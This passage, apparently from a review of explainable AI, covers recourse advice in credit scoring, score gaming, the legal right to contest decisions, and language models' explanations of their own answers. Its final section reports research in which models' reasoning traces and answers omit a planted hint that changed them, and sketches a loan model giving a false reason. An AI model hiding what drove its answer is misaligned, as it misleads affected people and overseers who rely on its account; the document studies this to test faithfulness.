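| Would have to change several inputs | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Could not get approval at all | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| LIME named no input that could be enough alone | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |
| SHAP named no input that could be enough alone | 77.3% | 100% | 46.8% |

The last two rows make LIME and SHAP look slightly worse than they are, because 59 percent of refused people in the HELOC data had no useful input to name. Among the 41 percent who did, SHAP named at least one for about 55 percent and LIME for 18 percent. Those results are still poor, and in the German data SHAP didn't name a useful input for anybody. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, helped only partly. The share of SHAP lists without a useful input fell from 77.3 to 70.3 percent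 in the HELOC data and from 100 to 65.1 percent in the German data.

Naming the right input may not be enough if the letter doesn't say which way to change it and by how much. With a more complex model, one applicant using 99 percent of their available credit could have got approval by cutting this to 66 percent, but not to 55 percent. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could qualify only by earning at least $581 less. No wording would turn these into sensible advice, because the fault is in the model. A developer can prevent such reversals by using a linear model, in which raising an input always moves the score in the same direction.

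Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive inputs, meaning those a person could change to get a different decision. For people who have none, they suggest that the lender could withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. Their lists are much better advice than SHAP's, but withholding the reasons seems wrong. An applicant refused because of their age needs to know the reason more than most applicants do. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to changeable inputs may lead people to believe that they controlled the outcome. A lender could avoid this by listing the main reasons and the possible changes separately.

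### Advice that expires

An applicant may spend four years following a bank's advice and then find it out of date because the bank has retrained its model. Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company whose model invites software engineers to an interview if they have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected candidate could earn the degree or install a tool that generates activity every day. If many choose the tool, activity no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model no longer uses it.

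A degree makes people better qualified, while GitHub activity is a result of being qualified. König and colleagues therefore compare ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse with an improvement-focused method, which looks for the cheapest action that makes a person likely to be qualified, and not just likely to be accepted:

min cost(x, a), subject to P(qualified after a | x) ≥ t

The researchers simulated what happens when an institution retrains its model on data that include people who followed the advice. In a college admissions example, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80 percent, whether the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. With the improvement-focused method, it didn't fall in any of the tests. The researchers had deliberately made results easier to change than causes, so a drop this large is possible but not necessarily typical.

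Even recommending a real cause of qualification can backfire. In another example, 55 percent of people with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them all. Among people without a degree, all the qualified ones are active on GitHub, so the model rejects those who aren't. If those rejected people earn degrees, only 18 percent of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to 43 percent. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

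Advice can also fail when places are limited, even if the model stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which candidates improve as advised and reapply, but one loses the place to a stronger newcomer. Its method gives recommendations designed to stay valid for a set period. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) treats this as an allocation problem, because it may be impossible for everyone to follow their individually best advice at once.

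According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the change gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would be fair to people who have spent years making the change. It would also make the bank bear the losses from bad advice, for example when it had to lend to people who had raised their score without becoming more likely to repay. A bank could limit that risk by recommending only changes that make repayment more likely and by stating how long the offer lasts.

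### Gaming the score

Lenders worry that people who know what would change a decision will manipulate it. The applicant in the loan example could borrow from a relative to repay the bank loan, gaining 10 points without owing any less. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts.

In their model, people choose the action with the greatest gain in score after subtracting its cost. For a single input with weight w, where an action of size a has a cost of c·a²/κ, the best action is a = κw / 2c, and κ sets how strongly people respond. People therefore put the most effort into inputs that carry a lot of weight and are easy to change, whether or not the change helps them repay. The bank retrains its model on the new data, people respond again, and so on. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this cycle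 settles if people's responses are weak enough. On real and partly simulated credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less reason to game the score. The proof assumes a linear score and known causal relationships, so a lender would first have to find out which inputs affect repayment.

Keeping a model secret does not reliably prevent people from gaming it. König and colleagues cite research showing that people can do so without direct access to the model. A bank could instead rely on inputs that nobody can alter. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that this may make a model harder to manipulate, but it would leave some people with no recourse. Using inputs that people can change only by becoming better borrowers is the more promising compromise.

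### Who has to do the work

Recourse also puts the work on the person the system turned down. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) warns that people may be blamed for not overturning a decision when they had no workable way to do so, which makes structural disadvantages look like individual failures. The same advice can also take much more effort for some people than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that raising a test score is easier for students who can afford tutoring and several attempts.

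Sometimes the burden comes from how a lender built its model. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. To get approval, the median young adult had to move at least one input by 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. Better data would remove much of that burden, and only the lender can collect it.

The best reply to this objection is to use recourse to audit the model as well as to advise applicants. Before a bank uses a model, it can calculate how difficult recourse would be for different groups, and repair the model if one group would have to do far more. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* also suggests sharing the responsibility with governments or other social planners. Tailoring the advice to each person is harder to justify. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender would need to know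 about people's health, families and plans, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. Offering several routes and letting applicants choose avoids most of this intrusion, although every additional route reveals more about the model.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that recourse usually starts after someone else has set the goal, such as credit or admission. People learn how to reach that goal but have no say in setting it. This is a good reason not to treat recourse as a complete account of people's freedom, but the advice is no less useful to someone who simply wants a loan.

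### What doctors and teachers would do

Professionals usually can't change the case in front of them, so they need a different kind of help. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. The doctors saw a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers saw a mock-up of one that assigns students to courses. They all described what they would do with the information on the screen. The researchers compiled a list of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions from the interviews.

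| Information | What participants would do with it |
|---|---|
| Which variables the model used | Compare the output with their own knowledge; think of alternatives; consult someone |
| What different inputs would have led to | Anticipate outcomes; change a decision; ask for support |
| Where the data came from | Set expectations; decide whether to use the system |
| Sources they trust, such as guidelines | Check the output; consult someone |
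| What other users decided, and why | Understand those choices; notice patterns across cases |
| How to get help or report a fault | Take steps outside the system, more than with any other information |

Attributions and counterfactuals provide at most the information in the first two rows. Participants mentioned trusted sources most often, and no method can compute these from the model. They also wanted to know what would happen after they reported a fault. One teacher, told that the system was 95 percent accurate, asked, "But what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?" A doctor expected an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and another teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error.

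Most of the actions the researchers counted were mental. They recorded 2,190 "mental state actions", such as understanding the model or thinking of another treatment, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions outside it. They are right that a doctor's most important response may be a thought. But they also count increased trust in the application as an action, and by that standard even a placebic explanation could be actionable. The catalogue is most useful as a source of predictions. A designer could predict that seeing the data sources will lead doctors to reject unsuitable recommendations, then test whether it does. The interviews can't show this, because the 14 participants only described what they would do.

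### What developers can repair

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most explanation methods lack a well-defined "object of control". These methods reveal something about a model but don't specify which part of the system someone could change, who has the authority to change it, or within what limits. A developer might alter the model's parameters or training data, while a doctor might want to impose a safety rule but be unable to retrain the model. An explanation can therefore be informative without showing anyone what to do next. The researchers accept that understanding a model is sometimes the goal, so their criticism applies to methods meant to support decisions, repairs or oversight.

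In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 18 of the 34 participants had used explanations to debug models. Twenty-six said explanations had helped significantly or moderately, but 13 had trouble fitting them into their work. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and the paper cites earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The survey therefore shows that developers value explanations, but not that explanations improved their models.

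The evidence is better for simple models. In one of LIME's early user studies, people improved a classifier by changing its features, so they had both an explanation and an obvious way to act on it. The credit model that penalised people for ever having defaulted is similar, because the audit identified one input that the developer could redefine.

Large neural networks are more difficult. One popular way to study them is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks their internal activity into many separate features, which ideally correspond to ideas that people recognise. If one feature stood for unsafe content, a developer might hope to suppress it to prevent unsafe answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which this approach was inadequate for steering models and did worse than simpler methods. They add that such interventions can damage the model's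 behaviour elsewhere. These results count against using the features to control a model, but the features might still help with diagnosis, since a developer who discovers an unwanted one could correct the training data instead of suppressing it.

In the loan example, the object of control is easy to find. An applicant who loses all credit for earlier jobs can't change the form, and a loan officer can correct only one case at a time, but a developer could change the form to count total employment instead of time in the current job. The applicant who moved to a job paying €60,000 would then keep credit for the two years and score 60 + 10 − 10 = 60, so the advice that failed before would work. The bank would first have to check whether total employment predicts repayment as well as time in the current job does.

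## Contesting a decision and what the law requires

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can object to it, or to its explanation, and someone examines the objection. An applicant who is refused a loan contests the decision by disputing the refusal. Recourse instead means accepting the bank's rule and changing the facts it is applied to, for example by earning more and applying again.

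Suppose the refused applicant had spent ten years in an earlier job that was missing from the form. With all twelve years counted, the score is 40 + 60 − 10 = 90, above the 60 needed. Advice to stay in the job for another four years would be accurate about the model, but this person needs the error corrected. People can object to a decision on several grounds, and they need different information for each.

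| Objection | Loan example | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The form counts two years of work instead of twelve | The inputs that the bank recorded |
| The calculation is wrong | The bank subtracted one loan twice and got 30 points | The rule, or someone who can rerun it |
| The rule is unfair or unlawful | Parents who stopped working for a few years lose points | The effect on such groups, and the bank's reasons for the rule |
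| The explanation is false | The letter blames income, but the model relied on the postcode | Someone with access to the model |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. State and colleagues follow legal scholars who read this right as requiring a way to object and an adequate response to objections.

### Three legal tasks

Fresz and colleagues describe three situations in which European law, and in part German law, creates a need for explanations.

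In its 2011 ISION judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out when company directors may rely on outside advice about a subject they don't know. The adviser must be independent and qualified, and the directors must provide all the necessary documents and check the advice for plausibility. Directors who neglect this may have to compensate the company for its losses. Fresz and colleagues report a consensus that the same conditions should apply to advice from an AI system.

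Lawyers disagree about how directors can check the plausibility of a black box's output. Some would accept basic knowledge of the software and regular monitoring as sufficient. Langenbucher argues that directors have never had to understand a human expert's thought processes, only to compare the expert's opinion with their own experience and knowledge of the market. Fresz and colleagues reply that directors must examine the expert's report itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions.

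The reply is convincing, because an explanation can expose errors that would be missed with the recommendation alone. Suppose a model recommends buying a supplier, and an attribution shows the supplier's rising sales as the main reason. A director who knows that most of the rise came from a single order can reject the advice for a specific reason. But an attribution contains much less than an expert's report. It lists influences without arguing for them, so the director has no argument to check for gaps.

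In the second situation, people such as loan applicants need to understand a decision well enough to object to it. In the third, manufacturers want to show that a product containing AI has no defects. EU product safety law allows some remaining risk if it is minimal and acceptable. But Fresz and colleagues say that manufacturers can't escape liability just because they couldn't foresee how their AI would behave in a particular dangerous situation.

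This is a simplified version of their table of requirements.

| | Director | Affected person | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check a decision for plausibility | Understand a decision and object to it | Show the absence of errors, as far as possible |
| Audience | Laypeople and experts in the subject | Laypeople | Machine learning experts |
| Correctness, or agreement between methods as a substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
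| Completeness, balanced against compactness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency, contrastivity and context | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controllability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence | In the prediction and the explanation | In both, if privacy allows | In the prediction |
| A way to object | No | Yes | No |
| Recommended explanation | Feature attribution or similar | Counterfactuals and attributions | Interpretable model or other global explanation |

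A manufacturer looking for defects can do without complete or consistent explanations. A method that shows only whether a model uses gender may be enough to expose discrimination. Engineers can also run an unstable method many times, which an applicant who gets one letter can't do.

Proving the absence of defects is much harder. Suppose engineers explain 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, find no fault, and would have noticed any fault present. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, up to about 0.3 percent of all decisions could still be faulty. For the payment-fraud model, which handles 4.2 million transactions a day, that would be up to about 12,600 faulty decisions daily. Fresz and colleagues therefore recommend interpretable models for this task, and documentation combined with several kinds of explanation where no such model exists.

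### Why current methods fall short

Fresz and colleagues consider correctness and confidence among the hardest requirements to meet. All three tasks depend on correctness, because a false explanation can make a bad decision look plausible, lead an applicant to contest the wrong thing or hide a defect. Since most current methods don't guarantee correctness, Fresz and colleagues accept agreement between methods as a substitute. A court should treat such agreement as weak evidence, however.

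The ISION rule requires a qualified adviser. A model's accuracy in tests shows how qualified it is in general, but a director also needs a confidence value to judge how reliable it is in the case at hand. The explanation also needs its own estimate of reliability, which current methods rarely provide. Giving applicants confidence values creates a privacy problem, since attackers can use the values to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train the model. Fresz and colleagues suggest limiting how many explanations each person can request.

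Fresz and colleagues also argue that counterfactuals alone don't give people enough to contest a decision. If an applicant's form omitted ten years of work, the bank could truthfully choose to say either "With an income of €60,000 you would have got the loan" or "Six years of employment would have been enough", but only from the second would the applicant notice the missing years. A list of the recorded inputs and their contributions would reveal the error in either case, so they are right to recommend attributions as well.

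### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on the right to an explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information indicating that her credit was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

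In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the score properly. The company provided nothing new after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

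The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. If a score were a weighted sum of three inputs, for example, she could work out the weights from the inputs and scores of three sufficiently different people, then use each further person's data to test whether the company really used that rule. But such a list could expose other people's data and the company's trade secrets, so the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

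On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It might be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. This supports the use of counterfactuals, but a single counterfactual wouldn't tell CK which data the company had used, so the ruling is compatible with Fresz and colleagues' view that people need more.

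The words "actually applied" also seem to make correctness a legal requirement. A company that sends an applicant the output of an unreliable post-hoc method may describe a procedure its model doesn't follow. The Court didn't say how much error it would tolerate or which methods would be good enough.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

The right CK relied on covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply.

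The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases because it also applies when a high-risk system only supports a human decision. It classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Articles 13 and 14 mainly concern the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Enable the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
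| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

In the loan example, a software company would have to enable the bank to interpret the score, and the bank would have to explain its decision to the applicant. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, point out that the Act contains little about the needs of the people who work with these systems. They study software that helps intensive care coordinators decide which patients can move to another ward. The hospital is the deployer, but the coordinators have to understand the predictions.

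The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then to postpone them. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of the Council's decision, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit scoring under the earlier date, so Articles 13 and 14 don't yet bind the bank or its supplier. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so postponing the high-risk duties doesn't by itself settle when applicants can rely on it. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

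The GDPR may change too. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate regulation to amend it, according to the website Agent Liability EU. The proposal would clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to refuse loans automatically, which would make the right to contest more important.

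In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for these. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and telling applicants that they didn't reach the required score isn't enough. These rules are older than modern AI and apply whether a person or a model decides. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, they don't entitle the applicant to have a person review the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute wrong entries in a credit bureau's file, which would help with an incorrect debt but not with a bank's decision to ignore earlier jobs.

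### What legal experts thought of four explanations

State and colleagues tested whether existing methods give people what they need to use their rights. They trained a random forest on German credit data and used it to refuse credit to imaginary customers. The model was right in 81.5 percent of test cases. They contacted about thirty legal experts, and nine completed a questionnaire in which they took the role of a bank's legal consultant and judged explanations meant for ordinary customers.

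Everyone saw a global SHAP explanation and two of three local explanations. Each expert judged two refusals, one of a customer who was high-risk and one of a customer the model had wrongly classified as high-risk.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP: a chart of the model's behaviour in general | 9 | Too little about the customer's own case; not adequate for contesting the decision |
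| Local SHAP: charts for this customer | 8 | Confusing charts; divided on whether it would help to contest the decision |
| DiCE: a table of altered customer data that would have led to approval | 6 | Enough to contest the decision, by a small majority, but not to check whether it was lawful |
| LORE: one rule for the refusal and one for approval | 4 | "Fairly intelligible" to one expert and "hardly helpful" to another |

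The experts had trouble with the charts and often asked for plain text. Some understood the altered customer data in the DiCE table but not how the method had produced it. LORE's rule did not make clear how other changes in the customer's circumstances would affect its threshold. One expert suspected that the global SHAP chart was misleading about whether moving money from a savings account to a current account would help.

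They also found important information missing, such as the data used to train the model, the weight of each factor in the customer's case and the risk level at which the bank refuses credit. Some wanted a justification for the decision as well as a description of how the model reached it. One said that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) likewise treats explainability and justifiability as two requirements of European law.

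One expert thought a DiCE explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" because it told the customer how to improve, but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. The comment illustrates how an explanation can support recourse by giving good advice, yet be a poor basis for contesting a decision.

The experts wanted mostly the same information whether the refusal was right or wrong. This makes sense because applicants must decide whether to object before they know if the bank made a mistake.

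The study is too small to rank the methods, and only four people judged LORE. It also relied on lawyers to imagine what customers would understand, so real customers might have different problems. But some of these lawyers had read about explainable AI and still found the charts hard to follow, so most bank customers are unlikely to do better. In the six follow-up interviews, the lawyers recommended combining text with charts, and one suggested a short answer, with more detail on request.

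### Scoring methods against the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't name any explanation methods. Eight experts interviewed for *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) described the Act's vagueness as an obstacle and called for rules specific to each field.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to make the choice of method more systematic. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires.

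For each group of properties, they calculate a weighted average:

group score = Σ (λ × rating / 5) / Σ λ

Here λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the law requires only in part. The overall score is the average of the groups. For Article 86, the calculation looks like this for SHAP and DiCE:

| Group | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: names no irrelevant inputs and misses no relevant ones | (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.0 | (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 |
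| Robustness: stability, and resistance to manipulation (λ = 0.5) | (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8 | (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4 |
| Complexity: brevity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP ranks first. Anchors, a method that produces short rules, is second with 0.68. The rankings stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2.

The ratings matter more than the weights, though. SHAP's 5 for both faithfulness properties is hard to defend, since its marginal and conditional versions can differ on whether an input matters at all. If SHAP got 3 for both instead, its overall score would fall to (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.67, and Anchors would come first.

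The scores also don't measure whether an affected person can understand an explanation and use it to object, although this is a main purpose of Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues set presentation aside and warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. Their framework is useful for excluding unsuitable methods. For example, it correctly rules out purely local methods for the technical documentation required by Article 11, which must describe the whole system. A bank that chose SHAP for its customer letters because of its score of 0.80 would still face the problems that State and colleagues' experts found.

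### What certifiers can do with explanations

Certifiers decide whether a product meets a standard before people use it. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Several had found errors using explanations, but they didn't expect explanations to provide assurance that a system is safe. Nearly all of them thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies, which is another reason for caution about compliance scores.

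Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but generally assume that the evidence is true. An explanation can be false even if the manufacturer is honest, so certifiers would need either to examine how the manufacturer produced it, which takes expertise in explainable AI, or to make the manufacturer guarantee that it is correct. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues doubt that manufacturers could give such a guarantee with current methods.

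Engineers normally test a few examples and assume that similar cases will behave the same way. This works for the loan formula because small differences in income always have small effects. But another expert pointed out that with a black box, engineers often can't tell which cases the model treats as similar, so a successful test may show little about the next case.

These opinions come from a small group of specialists from one region, but they fit the evidence on correctness. Explanations are most useful to certifiers for finding faults, alongside ordinary tests and, where possible, mathematical proofs of particular safety properties.

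### Explanation or disclosure

An explanation gives only some of the information about a decision, and the organisation that made the decision usually chooses what to include. Fresz and colleagues cite Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who argue that only disclosing the model itself allows proper scrutiny. If a bank's letter gives income as the reason for a refusal, the applicant can't find out whether their postcode also mattered. Someone with access to the model could check by running it again with a different postcode.

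Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) argue in *Lost in Translation* that the law requires reasons partly because having to justify a decision makes people decide more carefully, an effect it doesn't have on a model. In their view, AI explanations do little for the quality of decisions or for people's ability to defend themselves, but are very good at making the system seem trustworthy. They urge regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation.

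The danger they describe is real, since experiments show that persuasive explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. But their argument leaves out how explanations affect the people who build and choose the model. A bank that must tell thousands of customers they lost points for changing jobs has a reason to ask whether that rule makes sense. This works only if the explanations are correct and someone at the bank has to answer the complaints.

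Companies reply that disclosure would give away trade secrets. The GDPR recognises this interest, but doesn't let companies use it to refuse all information. One of State and colleagues' interviewees called the intellectual property argument "very instrumental". Explanations give away part of the secret anyway, since three counterfactuals were enough to reconstruct the loan formula. Another objection is that most people could do nothing with a large model's code.

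In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

This is a better solution than either full disclosure or explanation alone. The applicant gets an account they can read, and someone with access to the model can check whether it is true. However, this works only if authorities are able and willing to check. In CK's case, the enforcing authority had accepted an inadequate explanation, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. Authorities could reduce this burden by testing scoring models regularly without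 waiting for a complaint.

### Records for a later dispute

An applicant may contest a decision months later, after the bank has replaced its model. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant in winter and retrains its model in spring, so that each year of employment adds 2.5 points instead of 5. The original contributions were −10 for income and −20 for years employed. If the bank recalculates them in summer with the new model, it gets −10 for each. A letter with these numbers would correctly explain the new model, which didn't make the decision.

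The AI Act will require providers to build record-keeping into high-risk systems, and deployers to keep the logs. Fresz and colleagues advise directors and manufacturers to store explanations so they can defend themselves against legal claims. Directors should also record how they interpret an ambiguous heat map, because otherwise they could later claim whichever interpretation helps their case.

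Affected people need these records at least as much, since they have no copy of the model. For the loan decision, the bank would have to keep the recorded inputs, the model version, the comparison group, the explanation method's settings and the letter it sent. The recorded inputs would let the applicant prove that ten years of work were missing. If the applicant instead claimed that the letter was false, a court would need a working copy of the old model so that an expert could change one input at a time and see how the score changed.

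## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Most people now see AI explanations as text written by the same system that gave the answer. Methods such as SHAP calculate an explanation by running the model on other inputs, but a language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, one word or part of a word at a time. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes how the model arrived at the answer.

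Suppose a bank lets a language model read and decide loan applications. Its explanations could take four forms.

| Form | When it appears | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | After the answer | "Two years of employment is too short to show a stable income" |
| Reasoning trace, or chain of thought | Before the answer, as working notes | A page that goes through income, employment and debts before settling on a refusal |
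| Cited source | With the answer | A link to the bank's lending rules |
| Agent's report | After the system has carried out a task with other software | "I checked the credit file, compared it with the rules and sent the refusal" |

The reasons and sources a language model gives mostly argue that its answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that this differs from describing why the model gave the answer. A reasoning trace looks more like a record of how the model reached its answer, but many users never see it. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace.

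### A false reason for a refused loan

Suppose a loan applicant has an income of €40,000, two years of employment and one open loan. A branch employee has added a comment to the file: "I would not lend to this customer." The language model refuses the loan and writes that the applicant's income is solid, but that the bank looks for more than two years in the job. The applicant asks whether four more years would help. The model replies that they would strengthen the application considerably.

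A loan officer would find this reason plausible because it uses the applicant's own details, answers the follow-up question and names something the applicant can change. A developer then runs the application again with different entries.

| Years employed | Branch comment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Included | Refused |
| 12 | Included | Refused |
| 2 | Removed | Approved |
| 12 | Removed | Approved |

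The comment decided the case, and the length of employment made no difference. The applicant would wait four years for nothing, and wouldn't know to dispute the comment. The letter also fails the legal test in CK's case, which requires an account of the principles "actually applied". A reader couldn't tell any of this from the letter's wording.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test self-explanations in much the same way, by adding something to a question and checking whether its influence is acknowledged in the model's explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and reworded models' reasoning to see whether the answer changed. The models in those experiments are long out of date, but researchers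 still use both methods.

Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, Young counts the hint as having influenced the model.
4. A second language model judges whether the trace depends on the hint or reaches C without acknowledging it.

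The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. Across 10,276 influenced answers, it was 69.7 percent. Young also used a looser procedure that accepted any trace containing certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. These are the rounded results for half of the models:

| Model | Trace depends on the hint, according to the judge | Looser procedure |
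|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the looser procedure but seventh under the stricter one. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Such a trace passes a keyword search, but the reader doesn't learn from it what changed the answer.

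The measured rate also depends on how the hints are worded, so it is not a fixed property of a model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was almost twice as high, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit.

Models acknowledged hints about leaked answer keys in their traces 79.4 percent of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 percent of the time. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a bare answer without mentioning it, but more often mention a hint written as an equation. The branch comment most resembles the expert's opinion, so it is the kind of influence that models often leave out of their traces.

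Final answers, which are what users read, acknowledge the hint much less often than traces do. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of traces acknowledged it, compared with 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the counts don't quite establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of what is in a long trace. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually isn't told about the hint.

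*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The written steps may have led to the answer even if the hint influenced which steps the model took. This is a fair point about the trace, but it doesn't help the applicant, who needs to know about the comment.

### Why a trace can omit a cause

A model reads its own trace as it continues, so each step can affect the next one and the final answer. But at every step it can also read the original request, including any hint, and it does many calculations that never appear as text. The branch comment could affect whether the trace describes two years of employment as "steady" or "only two years", and how it resolves a close call, without the trace mentioning the comment.

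*Thought Branches* (2025) describes the possibility that a hint subtly biases a model's reasoning and that this bias accumulates mostly silently. The hint might instead change only the beginning or the end of the reasoning, or produce logic so bad that the model would reject it without the hint. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers restart the model from different points in the reasoning trace and compare the answers.

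Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a trace can misrepresent the model's reasoning.

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer, and the trace rationalises it | Plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the trace acknowledges it |
| Writing the trace gives the model room to calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Alter the trace and see whether performance falls as expected |
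| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the trace without changing its meaning and see whether performance falls |

No single test detects all three problems, and Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of tests. The evidence on the newest models is mixed. OpenAI reported results suggesting that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in its more powerful models.

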